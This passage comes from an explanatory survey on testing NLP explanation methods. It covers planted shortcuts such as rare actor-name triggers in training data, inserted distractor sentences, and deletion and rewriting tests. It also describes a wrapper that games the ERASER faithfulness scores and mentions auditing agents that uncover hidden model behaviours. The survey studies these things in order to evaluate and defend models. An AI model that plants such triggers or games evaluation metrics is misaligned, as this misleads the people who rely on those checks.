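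A developer therefore can't choose a method just because it did well on another model, or even on the same model with a simpler shortcut. Instead, they can use the protocol to plant the type of shortcut they suspect in their own model and data, and see which configuration finds it.

### Weaker cues and larger models

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* still recommends this test in 2026 because the protocol supplies a controlled ground truth for what a model relies on, which human rationales can't do. The scores, however, are outdated. They come from a single training run per model, on English texts with two classes, and from models far smaller than those in common use today. The shortcut was also unusually easy to learn, since it consisted of invented tokens, always indicated the correct label and appeared in a sixth of the training data.

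Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a more natural cue. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify excerpts from IMDB reviews, and inserted a "good" actor's name into a few positive excerpts and a "bad" actor's name into a few negative ones. The altered excerpts made up only 0.3 per cent of the training set, so the cue was far rarer than the ones Bastings and colleagues planted, but it still greatly reduced accuracy. Replacing the original name in positive test reviews with the "bad" actor's lowered accuracy from 84 to 54 per cent, and using the "good" actor's name in negative reviews lowered it from 70 to 33 per cent.

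Eshuijs and colleagues then compared each method's score for the "bad" actor's name with its score for a random name in the same reviews. LIME separated the two better than integrated gradients did. Their own method, which traces the prediction through a few of the model's attention heads to the input tokens, matched LIME on one measure of separation and beat it on another. It needed only one run of the model, while LIME needed 3,000. However, they had designed their method by studying this same shortcut, and they didn't test the gradient norm.

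Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested larger language models in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* by planting a decisive example instead of a decisive token. They gave six models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, a series of worked examples and a question. Most examples fitted two rules. For example, turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling the number of letters. A single example, such as "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", showed which rule was right, and a good salience method should rank that example among the top two.

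As with BERT, the gradient norm tended to do better than gradient times input and integrated gradients. But gradient methods tended to get worse as the models got larger, and no method worked reliably on all the tasks. The best baseline also changed, because these models have no mask token. In a test on the smallest model, zeros worked better than padding.

Deleting each example in turn was generally the most accurate method, as one would expect when the question can't be answered without the decisive example. But on one task with Gemma-2-2B, it ranked that example in the top two only 58 per cent of the time. The model had a default rule and needed the decisive example only when the default was wrong. Without that example, it was right 98 per cent of the time when one rule was correct and 0.5 per cent of the time when the other was. Because the two rules were equally common, its average accuracy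 was 49 per cent, about the same as guessing. Chance-level accuracy without a cue therefore does not prove that the model uses the cue in every text, so Bastings and colleagues' extra test with contradictory labels was worthwhile.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied real mistakes rather than planted cues. They used a propagation method to examine why a model preferred a wrong token to a right one. In one case, a user had forbidden commas and Qwen3-0.6B was about to write one. The method gave the word "commas" in the instruction no weight against writing a comma in this model, but a clear weight in the larger Qwen3-4B.

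On three of four benchmarks, Tan and colleagues saw a pattern of this kind in most of the failures they analysed. Many errors in mathematics remained unexplained even after they traced the model's internal states. They analysed only the 17 to 41 per cent of failures in which they could identify a clear wrong token and a right one that corrected the answer. The true causes were unknown, so they had to judge for themselves whether a highlight explained a failure. Their judgement has some independent support, since masking about two top-ranked tokens on average was enough to turn the model away from its error.

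### When nobody knows what to look for

Precision@k compares a ranking with a list of shortcut tokens, but a developer facing an unknown fault has no such list. The developer instead has to notice that a highlighted word shouldn't matter. This is easy with a token like #0 but harder with an actor's name, which looks natural in a film review.

Adebayo and colleagues studied this problem with images. In one experiment, they trained a model to estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays, and added a hospital tag to all the training images of children before puberty. The model came to rely on the tag. When it was given X-rays with the tag, four salience methods highlighted the tag fairly well. Their similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. But the methods also highlighted the tag for a normal model that didn't rely on it, with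 similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. Also, someone who doesn't know about the tag may never inspect an X-ray that has one.

They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a model that relied on a false cue, the median answer was 4 without any explanation and 3 with highlights from SmoothGrad, a gradient method. The highlights made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Warning participants about possible false cues left the SmoothGrad median at 3. The median fell to 2 only when participants received both a warning and a different kind of explanation, TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the user has named.

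In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them. After seeing the explanations, almost all the participants identified snow as the cue, but nearly half had mentioned it beforehand, so it was easy to guess. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), highlights closely matched the misleading background of dog pictures, but people still didn't convincingly reject the model, so accurate highlights are evidently not enough if the reader doesn't recognise the fault.

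*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a less negative view, arguing that some explanation methods may be effective even for unknown cues. There is less evidence from text. Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted words in IMDB reviews and asked people to find them. People did so more accurately with a method that combines highlights with influential training examples, but they knew that there was something to find. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), people who saw predictive words without an explanation often invented their own explanations, which were often wrong, so a highlight can mislead readers even when it is faithful to the model.

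Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that any method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at some tasks, including detecting spurious features. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sum of its scores for each. Integrated gradients has both properties, and the gradient norm has neither. Methods with both properties don't always fail, since integrated gradients found nearly every single-token shortcut in the LSTM. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it.

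In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) traced model behaviour to causes that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut this to 1 in 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

The researchers then tested whether three tools that interpret a model's internal activations would help an AI agent predict the effect of such edits. The tools produce descriptions rather than highlighted words. One of them, the activation oracle, had done fairly well on planted faults. In Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues' *AuditBench* (2026), an investigating agent identified 8 of 14 hidden behaviours more often with the oracle than by only chatting with the model. On the natural behaviours, none of the three tools improved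 the agent's predictions over reading the transcript. Their outputs usually mentioned both the text to be edited and the behaviour. But when Karvonen and colleagues checked one tool's descriptions for an explicit statement that the text caused the behaviour, they found one for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had changed the behaviour.

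## Adding distracting text to test inputs

The false cues in the last two sections were part of the training data, so the models could learn to associate them with the label. Researchers can also add a distracting sentence only to the test inputs, so that the extractor is never trained to select that particular sentence. If the extractor selects it anyway, the sentence probably resembles text the extractor learned to select, or appears in a position where it learned to select text.

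The test comes from research on question answering. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added misleading sentences to passages from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles. The correct answers stayed the same, but the average score of sixteen published systems fell from 75 to 36 per cent. (The score is an F1 for the words of the answer, not for a rationale.)

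Current language models still have this weakness. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) added one irrelevant sentence to medical exam questions. For a question with "teardrop cells" as a wrong answer, they added that the patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers. Nine open-weight models lost between 19 and 32 points of accuracy. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers kept whichever candidate sentence most misled another model.

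### Three kinds of added text

Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, applied the test to rationale extractors. They added one of three things to each test input:

- **Random words**, drawn from the vocabulary of the task.
- **A Wikipedia sentence** on an arbitrary subject, such as the design of Sonic the Hedgehog.
- **A related sentence** that resembles the evidence but leaves the correct label unchanged.

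Chen and colleagues added a related sentence such as "The tea looks horrible" to positive reviews of a beer's appearance, and a compliment to negative ones. For FEVER, where the system checks a claim against a text, they altered the claim itself, changing "Jennifer Lopez was married" to "Jason Bourne was unmarried". A2I's attacker, by contrast, can only select text already in the review.

The test is fair only if adding the related sentence leaves the correct label unchanged. For example, a sentence about a filthy car would not affect a hotel's cleanliness label, but one about a filthy carpet might.

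Chen and colleagues measured accuracy before and after the insertion, along with two properties of the rationale. The attack capture rate is the share of the inserted text that the extractor selects, averaged over all test inputs:

capture rate = (inserted tokens in the rationale) / (all inserted tokens)

If the extractor selects whole sentences, each input counts as 1 or 0. The second measure, gold rationale F1, is the usual measure of overlap with human annotations, calculated with and without the added text.

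The capture rate is easy to misread when the extractor selects single words. "The tea looks horrible." has five tokens, including the full stop. An extractor that selects only "horrible" has a capture rate of 0.2, and one that selects the other four tokens has a rate of 0.8, but the first is much more likely to mislead the predictor.

### Accuracy before and after

Chen and colleagues compared VIB and SPECTRA with an ordinary BERT model that received the full text. SPECTRA searches for the best-scoring selection within a fixed length limit instead of drawing words at random.

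Random words and Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only about 1 or 2 points, so extra text alone does little harm. The related sentences lowered scores much more. The table shows scores before and after a related sentence was added, averaged over placing it at the start and at the end. Scores are answer F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other datasets. The last column shows a version of VIB also trained on human rationales, which were not available for training on the beer and hotel reviews.

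| Dataset | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA | VIB with human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
| Beer appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 | – |
| Hotel cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 | – |

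Extraction worked best on the beer reviews. The full-text model's accuracy fell to 59.5 per cent, below the 68.9 per cent it would get by always predicting the more common label. SPECTRA lost less than 6 points because its extractor usually kept the misleading word away from the predictor.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the extractors are generally more robust on every dataset except the hotel reviews. The size of the drop in scores supports this conclusion better than the final scores do. On MultiRC, all the systems ended within a point of one another, and the extractors dropped less mainly because they had started lower. On SQuAD, the full-text model still scored higher after the insertion. The extractors have a clear advantage only on the beer reviews and, for VIB, on FEVER.

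### Why a dirty car changed the hotel's label

On the hotel reviews, both extractors did far worse than the full-text model. Chen and colleagues traced this to the adjective in the inserted sentence. When they inserted "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", VIB selected the adjective 98.5 per cent of the time. When the adjective was "old" or "new", VIB selected it 50 per cent of the time. The VIB model trained on beer reviews selected "horrible" or "fabulous" only 20.5 per cent of the time when the inserted sentence was about tea.

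An extractor for hotel cleanliness should select the word "dirty" when it describes the hotel. In a hotel review it nearly always does, so training did little to teach VIB to check what was dirty. Whether a phrase is causal evidence depends on both the property and the thing that has it, but VIB had learned to detect only the property.

The beer results fit this explanation. "Horrible" is a general complaint, but "ugly" is specifically about looks. When Chen and colleagues inserted "The carpet looks really ugly" or "The carpet looks really beautiful" into the beer reviews, VIB's accuracy fell to 83.1 per cent, compared with 88.0 in the main test.

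Extraction probably made the hotel errors worse. The full-text model could weigh "dirty" against the rest of the review, whereas VIB's predictor received only about 15 per cent of the words, including "dirty". Masking protects the predictor if it removes the distractor, but gives the distractor more weight if it remains.

VIB's accuracy on the hotel reviews fell by almost 35 points, but neither rationale measure gave much indication of this. Its gold rationale F1 fell only from 23.5 to 22.6. Its capture rate was 18.4 per cent, hardly more than the 15 per cent expected from a random selection of the same length. An extractor that picks the adjective and ignores the rest of a short sentence would probably score about this low. For word-level extractors, how often the rationale includes the misleading word itself is therefore a more informative measure.

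### The effect of position

The distractor's position can matter as much as its content. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the distractor came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last. The averages in the table do not show this difference. On FEVER and MultiRC, the capture rate also declined as Chen and colleagues moved the distractor towards the end.

They suggest that the extractors had picked up a bias from the position of evidence in the training data, as RNP did with the planted comma. However, *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) found that insertions near the end did more damage than those at the start to rationales for film reviews and MultiRC, where the human-marked evidence also tends to be near the end. Testing only one position can therefore miss a serious weakness.

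### What training on human rationales changes

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues penalised the extractor during training for departing from the evidence people had marked. On MultiRC, this raised VIB's gold rationale F1 from 15.8 to 36.1, but it also raised the capture rate from 35.8 to 58.7 per cent. With the distractor in the text, F1 fell to 22.7, erasing much of the improvement.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*, found the same problem with RNP on MultiRC and FEVER. Extractors that had learned from human rationales selected 60.0 to 92.4 per cent of the distractor's tokens, but only 8.2 to 17.8 per cent of the other tokens. Their explanation is that people mark the passage that bears on the question, so the extractor learns to select text that matches the question. It therefore selects the distractor, which is a reworded copy of the question.

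A higher capture rate can therefore be a side effect of getting better at the task. Chen and colleagues set VIB to select about a fifth of each MultiRC text, roughly the share that annotators marked. A random selection of that size would have an F1 of about 20, so the unsupervised VIB, at 15.8, was no better than chance at finding the evidence. An extractor that doesn't favor text related to the question should be less likely to select a distractor built from the question, so its lower capture rate doesn't show that it is better at telling evidence from distractors.

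On FEVER, with the distractor at the start, VIB selected the distractor more often when trained with human rationales (in 88 per cent of texts, against 56 without them), but it also selected the real evidence more often (88 per cent against 66). Its overall accuracy was slightly higher with human rationales (84.9 per cent against 83.0). Both versions were right more than 90 per cent of the time when they selected the evidence and left out the distractor, and about 74 per cent of the time when they selected the distractor and left out the evidence. The texts in the second group may have been harder, which could explain some of that gap.

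Training on human rationales can also improve a model's highlights without changing what the model relies on. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained sentiment classifiers that had no separate extractor, and penalised them when their top-layer attention weights differed from human rationales. Agreement between those weights and the human rationales rose from 35.6 to 78.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. But when the researchers measured agreement with DecompX, a salience method that accounts for all the layers, it went from 58.5 to 58.4. Training seems to have moved the classifiers' use of other words into lower layers, which the penalty didn't cover.

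Accuracy on reviews from other sources still improved slightly on average, so greater reliance on the human-marked words is unlikely to be the reason. When Ferreira and colleagues forced high agreement with a method that covers every layer, the output of the other salience methods did change, but the classifiers became less accurate.

### Training an extractor to leave text out

Instead of showing the extractor what to select, one can show it what to ignore. Chen and colleagues call their version augmented rationale training. It works as follows:

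1. Take two random sentences from Wikipedia.
2. Insert them at random positions in a training text, without changing its label.
3. Add a penalty when the extractor selects either of them.

The method needs no examples of the distractors used in the test. On FEVER, VIB's accuracy with the related sentence rose from 82.6 to 87.0 per cent, almost the same as without a distractor. For the version with human rationales, accuracy rose from 81.4 to 86.1 per cent, and the drop caused by the distractor shrank from 8.8 points to 3.9, the largest improvement among the models tested. On MultiRC, both versions gained about 2 points.

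The rationales also improved. On FEVER, the share of texts in which VIB selected the real evidence and left out the distractor rose from 32 to 65 per cent. When VIB was trained with human rationales, the share rose from 11 to 64 per cent. Once the extractor had learned to leave text out, training with human rationales did not further improve this share or accuracy with the distractor on FEVER. The version trained with them selected the real evidence more often (in 89 per cent of texts, compared with 71), but it also selected the distractor more often (30 per cent, compared with 9).

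It is less clear why training on unrelated Wikipedia sentences should help against a sentence written to resemble the claim. The extractor may learn to notice sentences that don't fit their surroundings. "Jason Bourne was unmarried" resembles a claim about Jennifer Lopez's marriage but is out of place in her biography. Hong and colleagues found that language models' internal representations contain information about how well a sentence fits its surroundings. In 78 to 93 per cent of the medical questions where a distractor turned a right answer into a wrong one, the distractor was the sentence that fitted the rest of the case least well.

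If that is what the extractor learns, the benefit may not extend to distractors that do fit. In *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, Khan and T (2026) trained a small classifier on texts surrounded by office notices. It was 13.2 points more accurate than a version trained on short texts alone when the surrounding text was encyclopedic, a kind neither the notices nor the rest of its training had included. It was 2.0 points less accurate than that version when the surrounding text came from the inputs of other classification tasks. The study tested one model, without an extractor, on synthetic documents, so the result is only suggestive.

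Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained their extractors on the type of distractor they later used in testing, and marked every distractor token to be left out. On MultiRC and FEVER, the extractors then selected 6 per cent or less of the distractor. With BERT on FEVER, accuracy with the distractor was 87.7 per cent, compared with 78.9 per cent for an ordinary classifier and 84.8 per cent for one trained on the same distractors without those marks.

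However, these extractors also selected more than 95 per cent of the remaining text. They filtered out the distractors well, but a rationale that includes nearly everything else doesn't explain a label. When the researchers switched the target to human rationales and kept the distractors in the training data, the extractors selected only 14 to 24 per cent of the genuine text. They still selected almost none of the distractor on FEVER, but 10 to 32 per cent of it on MultiRC. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues note that they tested only one known type of insertion.

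### When the rationale changes but the prediction does not

The tests described so far mainly used accuracy to detect failures. Zhang, Kong and colleagues instead looked for added text that changes the rationale but not the prediction. They used a computer search with access to the model's internals to find short strings of words that had this effect across a whole dataset. All five extraction methods they tested were vulnerable on all five datasets.

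They also compared these strings with Chen and colleagues' handwritten sentences, using SPECTRA on the beer reviews.

| | Handwritten sentences | Strings found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.1 → 76.9 | 91.7 → 91.1 |
| Agreement with annotations | 38.3 → 37.0 | 38.6 → 26.9 |
| Capture rate | 14.9 | 51.1 |

Adding the handwritten sentences mostly changed the predictions, while adding the strings mostly changed the rationales, so neither test can replace the other. The handwritten sentences lowered SPECTRA's accuracy by 14 points here, compared with under 6 in Chen and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that robustness depends heavily on how a method is implemented and trained.

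The new selections often looked like degeneration, with RNP shifting towards punctuation and uninformative words in 57 per cent of the affected beer reviews. The predictions could survive because the selections still contained much of the evidence. SPECTRA kept about 83 per cent of the human-marked words it had selected before the insertion, but added many uninformative ones.

Neither BERT nor training on human rationales prevented the damage. Zhang, Kong and colleagues also trained RNP on altered film reviews and MultiRC texts to make its predictions more robust, but this did not reliably make its rationales more robust. In one case, a GRU model for film reviews, the rationales became more fragile. This makes sense because this training rewards the extractor only for a correct label, which it can get with or without irrelevant words in the rationale.

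These figures show that a model's rationale can change even when its prediction stays the same. They don't measure how often rationales go wrong on ordinary text, because a search tailored to a model's internals finds worst cases.

### What a captured distractor says about causal evidence

As with a planted cue, the experimenter knows that the added sentence isn't causal evidence, because mentioning the tea doesn't change how the beer looks. An extractor that selects "horrible" from it has made a mistake. If the prediction also changes, the mistake has affected the label.

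Leaving out the added sentence proves much less than selecting it, as with the comma. An extractor could ignore the sentence about tea every time and still choose the one about aroma as evidence for a beer's appearance. Testing for natural cues like this requires distractors that fit the text, but those are harder to write without changing the label.

A low capture rate is therefore useful only alongside good agreement with annotations on the original text. Even then, it shows only that the extractor can reject one kind of false evidence. It doesn't show that the label depends on the selected text, and neither does a sentence's influence on the answer. Hong and colleagues found that the most influential sentence in medical questions was often a key clinical finding when there was no distractor, but could be the distracting sentence about a parrot when there was one.

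## Deleting and rewriting text to test dependence

Adding a distractor only shows whether an extractor selects irrelevant text. To test whether the passages it normally selects matter, researchers delete or rewrite them. Deleting a passage shows whether the model's prediction depends on it, and careful rewriting can also show whether the correct label does.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

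DeYoung and colleagues included two deletion measures in ERASER. Let m(x) be the probability a model assigns to its predicted label given the full text x. Then m(r) is the probability it assigns to the same label given only the rationale r, and m(x∖r) is the probability given the text without r.

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

A good rationale has a sufficiency score close to zero or below, because the model is about as confident with the rationale alone as with the full text. It also has a high comprehensiveness score, because the model loses confidence without it. (Neither is the same as the probability of necessity and sufficiency, a causal quantity that some extractors are trained to maximise.)

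Suppose a classifier receives whole beer reviews but relies on a full stop, as RNP did with the murky beer. The table compares two possible rationales, using invented probabilities for the label "positive appearance".

| | Rationale: the full stop | Rationale: "semi-opaque honey" |
|---|---|---|
| Full review, m(x) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rationale alone, m(r) | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Review without the rationale, m(x∖r) | 0.0 | 0.9 |
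| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.9 | 0.0 |

The full stop gets perfect scores on both measures because the model's confidence doesn't drop when the input is only the full stop, and drops to zero when the full stop is removed. The description of the beer's colour gets the worst scores on both. Neither formula uses the correct label, so a perfect score is no evidence that the rationale determines that label.

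Salience methods rank words instead of selecting them, so DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the ranked words in turn and average the results. On Movie Reviews, LIME's ranking had a comprehensiveness of 0.19, compared with 0.13 for attention and 0.06 for a random ranking. DeYoung and colleagues don't apply the measures to RNP, which they consider faithful by construction because its predictor receives only the rationale.

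### Fragments that nobody wrote

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency share a weakness with occlusion, since a model may lose confidence simply because text with gaps is unfamiliar. The problem is more serious when the two measures are combined, because subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness cancels m(x) and leaves m(r) − m(x∖r). The result depends on how the model responds to two fragments, the rationale alone and the text without it, and the full text determines only which label's probability to track.

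Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this. They trained an extra BERT model to recognise whether an input was a full text, a rationale or the text left after removing a rationale, then wrapped it around an ordinary classifier. Full texts went to the classifier as usual, so its predictions and highlights stayed the same. The wrapper gave the matching label complete confidence if the input looked like a rationale and zero confidence if it looked like leftover text.

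On film reviews, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention and from 0.38 to 0.82 for LIME. Even for randomly chosen words, the score rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's score without the wrapper. The classifier's F1 on full reviews stayed at 92.4.

The experiment shows that these scores can go from very poor to very good while everything a user would see stays the same, though few developers would build such a wrapper on purpose. The scores are most useful for comparing highlights on a single fixed model, and least useful when somebody has trained the model to score well on them.

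Hsia and colleagues discuss two remedies from earlier research. One is to delete the highest-ranked words from all the training and test texts, train a new model, and measure how much accuracy drops. The new model has been trained on texts with gaps, but it is a different model from the one being explained. In the full-stop example, a model retrained without full stops would learn from the descriptions of the beer and do well. The test would suggest that the full stop was unimportant, although the original model used nothing else.

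The other remedy is to include randomly masked texts in the original training data, so that the model is trained on fragments from the start. This works only if a developer can train the model that way, and it may change what the model relies on.

EVAL-X, the separate evaluator that Jethani and colleagues trained on randomly masked inputs, can also be gamed. After a classifier labelled a film review, Hsia and colleagues selected the ten words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. EVAL-X's accuracy was 83.7 per cent on these ten words and 92.4 per cent when 100 words were selected, compared with 92.5 per cent for the classifier on full reviews.

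Hsia and colleagues count these selections as a code, since they depend only on the predicted label and not on how the classifier reached it. The selections are not faithful, but words typical of positive reviews are often real praise, so it may be correct for the evaluator to treat them as support for the label. EVAL-X would still detect a code made of commas and full stops, so it remains a reasonable test for degeneration, though not for faithfulness.

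### Optimizing a mask for both measures

The two measures can also serve as a goal. Brinner and Zarrieß, whose method searches for a mask on an already trained classifier, give each word a value λ between 0 and 1 and blend the text x with a blank input b:

kept text = λ · x + (1 − λ) · b

hidden text = (1 − λ) · x + λ · b

The search adjusts λ so that the classifier assigns the chosen label a high probability from the kept text and a low one from the hidden text. A size penalty keeps the mask small. Each word's value also influences its neighbours, which favours unbroken passages.

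They tested the method on Movie Reviews with BERT. The table compares it with three other methods, including Shapley value sampling, which adds words in random order and records how much each one changes the output. Ranking precision is the mean average precision of the word scores, measured against the words that people marked.

| Method | Word F1 | Phrase F1 | Ranking precision | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
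|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask optimization | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.469 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Occlusion | 0.432 | 0.125 | 0.448 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.076 | 0.380 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.428 | 0.079 | 0.439 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

Mask optimization agreed best with the human rationales on all three agreement measures, and only Shapley value sampling beat it on both deletion measures. Word F1 is weaker evidence of agreement than the other two measures because annotators marked 31.4 per cent of the words in these reviews. Highlighting every word would therefore give a precision of 0.314, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.48. A random ranking would have a precision of only about 0.31, and phrase F1 depends on finding the right boundaries.

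The method's preference for unbroken passages helps it match the text that people mark, but it could make a single-token cue harder to spot. If a classifier relied on a full stop, the mask might also cover the words around it, and a reader would probably attribute the prediction to those words. The search is also slow, taking two to three minutes per text with BERT.

### Does sufficiency predict what a model can learn from?

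If a human rationale is sufficient for a model's prediction, training on such rationales might help the model. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested this on six datasets with four models of 110 to 160 million parameters (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo). The tasks were to recognise arguments, film sentiment and hate speech, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another and whether a sentence contains a given type of phrase or name.

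They calculated m(x) − m(r) as in ERASER, but with human rationales and the probability of the correct label. Scores were similar whether they removed or masked the words outside the rationale. In one example, the model was more confident that a film review was positive when given only the words "the greatest family-oriented" than when given the full sentence. Kamp and colleagues rename the measure "contextual impact", because a high score means that the words outside the rationale greatly increase the probability of the correct label.

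They then trained each model again with a penalty, similar to that of Ferreira and colleagues, for attention weights that differed from the human rationales. Across 14 versions of the tasks and four models, this raised the average F1 in 27 of 56 cases. The clearest gain was for BERT on arguments about unfamiliar topics, where F1 rose by 14 per cent, compared with 1 per cent on familiar topics.

Sufficiency did not reliably predict these gains. For BERT, tasks with more sufficient rationales tended to benefit more, with a correlation of −0.49 between contextual impact and improvement. But this correlation is based on six data points and is far from significant (p = 0.33). For the other models, the relationship was weak or absent.

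Individual texts often showed the reverse of the pattern Kamp and colleagues had expected. On the task where training on rationales had helped BERT most, they compared the 10% of texts with the highest contextual impact to the 10% with the lowest. The BERT model trained on rationales was 62 percentage points more accurate on the high-impact texts. They conclude that contextual impact captures how a rationale interacts with its context, not how informative the rationale is.

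Part of that gap probably comes from the formula. When a model misclassifies a text, m(x) for the correct label is low, so m(x) − m(r) tends to be low as well. The model is therefore more likely to be right on texts with high contextual impact, whatever the quality of the rationale.

### Rewriting the evidence

Rewriting replaces a passage with other natural text, so it leaves no gap. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to revise IMDB film reviews so that the opposite label became correct, while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. In a review of a sports film, one worker changed one of the "worst" scenes to one of the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

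The method depends on the distinction between causal evidence and surface cues. A person has to make that distinction to rewrite a review.

Workers also revised pairs of sentences from SNLI, the dataset behind e-SNLI. In one pair, the first sentence, "Students are inside of a lecture hall", entails the second, that they are indoors. Changing the second sentence to put the students on a soccer field makes the pair a contradiction. Other workers checked the labels of the new pairs, and Kaushik and colleagues discarded about 9 per cent of the data.

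The table shows the accuracy of an LSTM sentiment classifier on original and revised film reviews.

| Training reviews | Accuracy on originals (%) | Accuracy on revisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3 | 55.7 |
| Revised | 62.5 | 89.1 |
| Both | 81.7 | 92.0 |

A revised review keeps most of its original words, including those that reveal the genre. One reason accuracy fell from 79.3 to 55.7 per cent is that a classifier that relies on the unchanged words will keep its old prediction, which is now wrong. Another is that some edits are subtle. Workers put quotation marks around praise to make it sarcastic, or wrote that a world was "supposed to be" fantastic, and a small classifier could miss these edits even if it relied on real evidence. BERT did better on the revised reviews, but its accuracy fell by more than 30 points on sentence pairs with a revised first sentence.

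The edits may also have introduced new cues. The classifier trained and tested on revised reviews scored 89.1 per cent, almost ten points more than the one trained and tested on originals, so the revisions were apparently easier to classify. People asked to reverse a review's sentiment quickly may use the same few phrases.

There is usually no single set of words that has to change, so a passage that one worker left alone can still be evidence. When two workers revised the same review, the positions they edited overlapped by only 25.5 per cent on average (intersection over union). The overlap fell from 41.6 per cent for the shortest reviews to 16.2 per cent for the longest.

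Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that small edits produce simplistic changes, so they use a language model to write looser versions with more varied wording. Training on these versions sometimes improved sentiment classifiers more than training on human revisions did. Small edits are better for testing dependence, however, because when half a review changes, it is hard to tell which change altered the prediction.

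### A two-way test

Rewriting text lets researchers change the evidence and the surface cue separately. For example, a classifier might predict a beer's appearance score from a review that praises both its look and its aroma.

1. Rewrite the evidence and leave the cue. "Dark brown with a light tan head" becomes "dishwater grey with no head", and the praise for the aroma stays. The correct appearance label changes.
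2. Restore the original, then change the cue and leave the evidence. The "excellent aroma of dark fruit" becomes "a stale aroma of wet cardboard", and the description of the look stays. The correct appearance label does not change.

People should confirm both labels without knowing which edit they are judging. The model's predictions then fall into one of four cells.

| | Changing the cue changes the prediction | Changing the cue does not change the prediction |
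|---|---|---|
| **Rewriting the evidence changes the prediction** | The model depends on both, or is unstable under any edit | The model depends on the evidence and not on this cue |
| **Rewriting the evidence does not change the prediction** | The model depends on the cue and neglects the evidence | The model depends on something else, or either passage alone is not enough to change its mind |

A control edit, which paraphrases the text but preserves both the evidence and the cue, helps with the top-left cell. If this edit also changes the prediction, the model is simply unstable. Recording probabilities helps with the bottom-right cell, since a fall from 0.95 to 0.60 shows some dependence even though the predicted label stays the same.

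The table describes the model, so readers need to consider it alongside the rationale. If the result is in the bottom-left cell, sufficiency and comprehensiveness would identify a problem with a rationale that highlights the look, but not with one that highlights the aroma.

When it is unclear whether a highlighted passage is evidence or a surface cue, people can rewrite only that passage and try to change the text's correct label. If they succeed, the label depends on the passage. Failure is less conclusive, because other evidence in the text may be enough to support the original label.

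### UNMASK

Human rewriting is expensive. Kaushik and colleagues paid 65 cents per revision and spent over $10,000 in total. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the second half of the two-way test, including the search for cues to change. The method has five main steps.

1. The language model GPT-4o receives small batches of unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns. It writes a line of code for each one, such as a check for "no", "not" or "never" in the second sentence of a pair.
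2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that go with a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for confirmation.
3. A screening step looks at texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. It keeps the pattern if the classifier predicts the associated label more often on these texts than on texts without the pattern.
4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new text without access to the intended answer.
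5. The pattern counts as exploited if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

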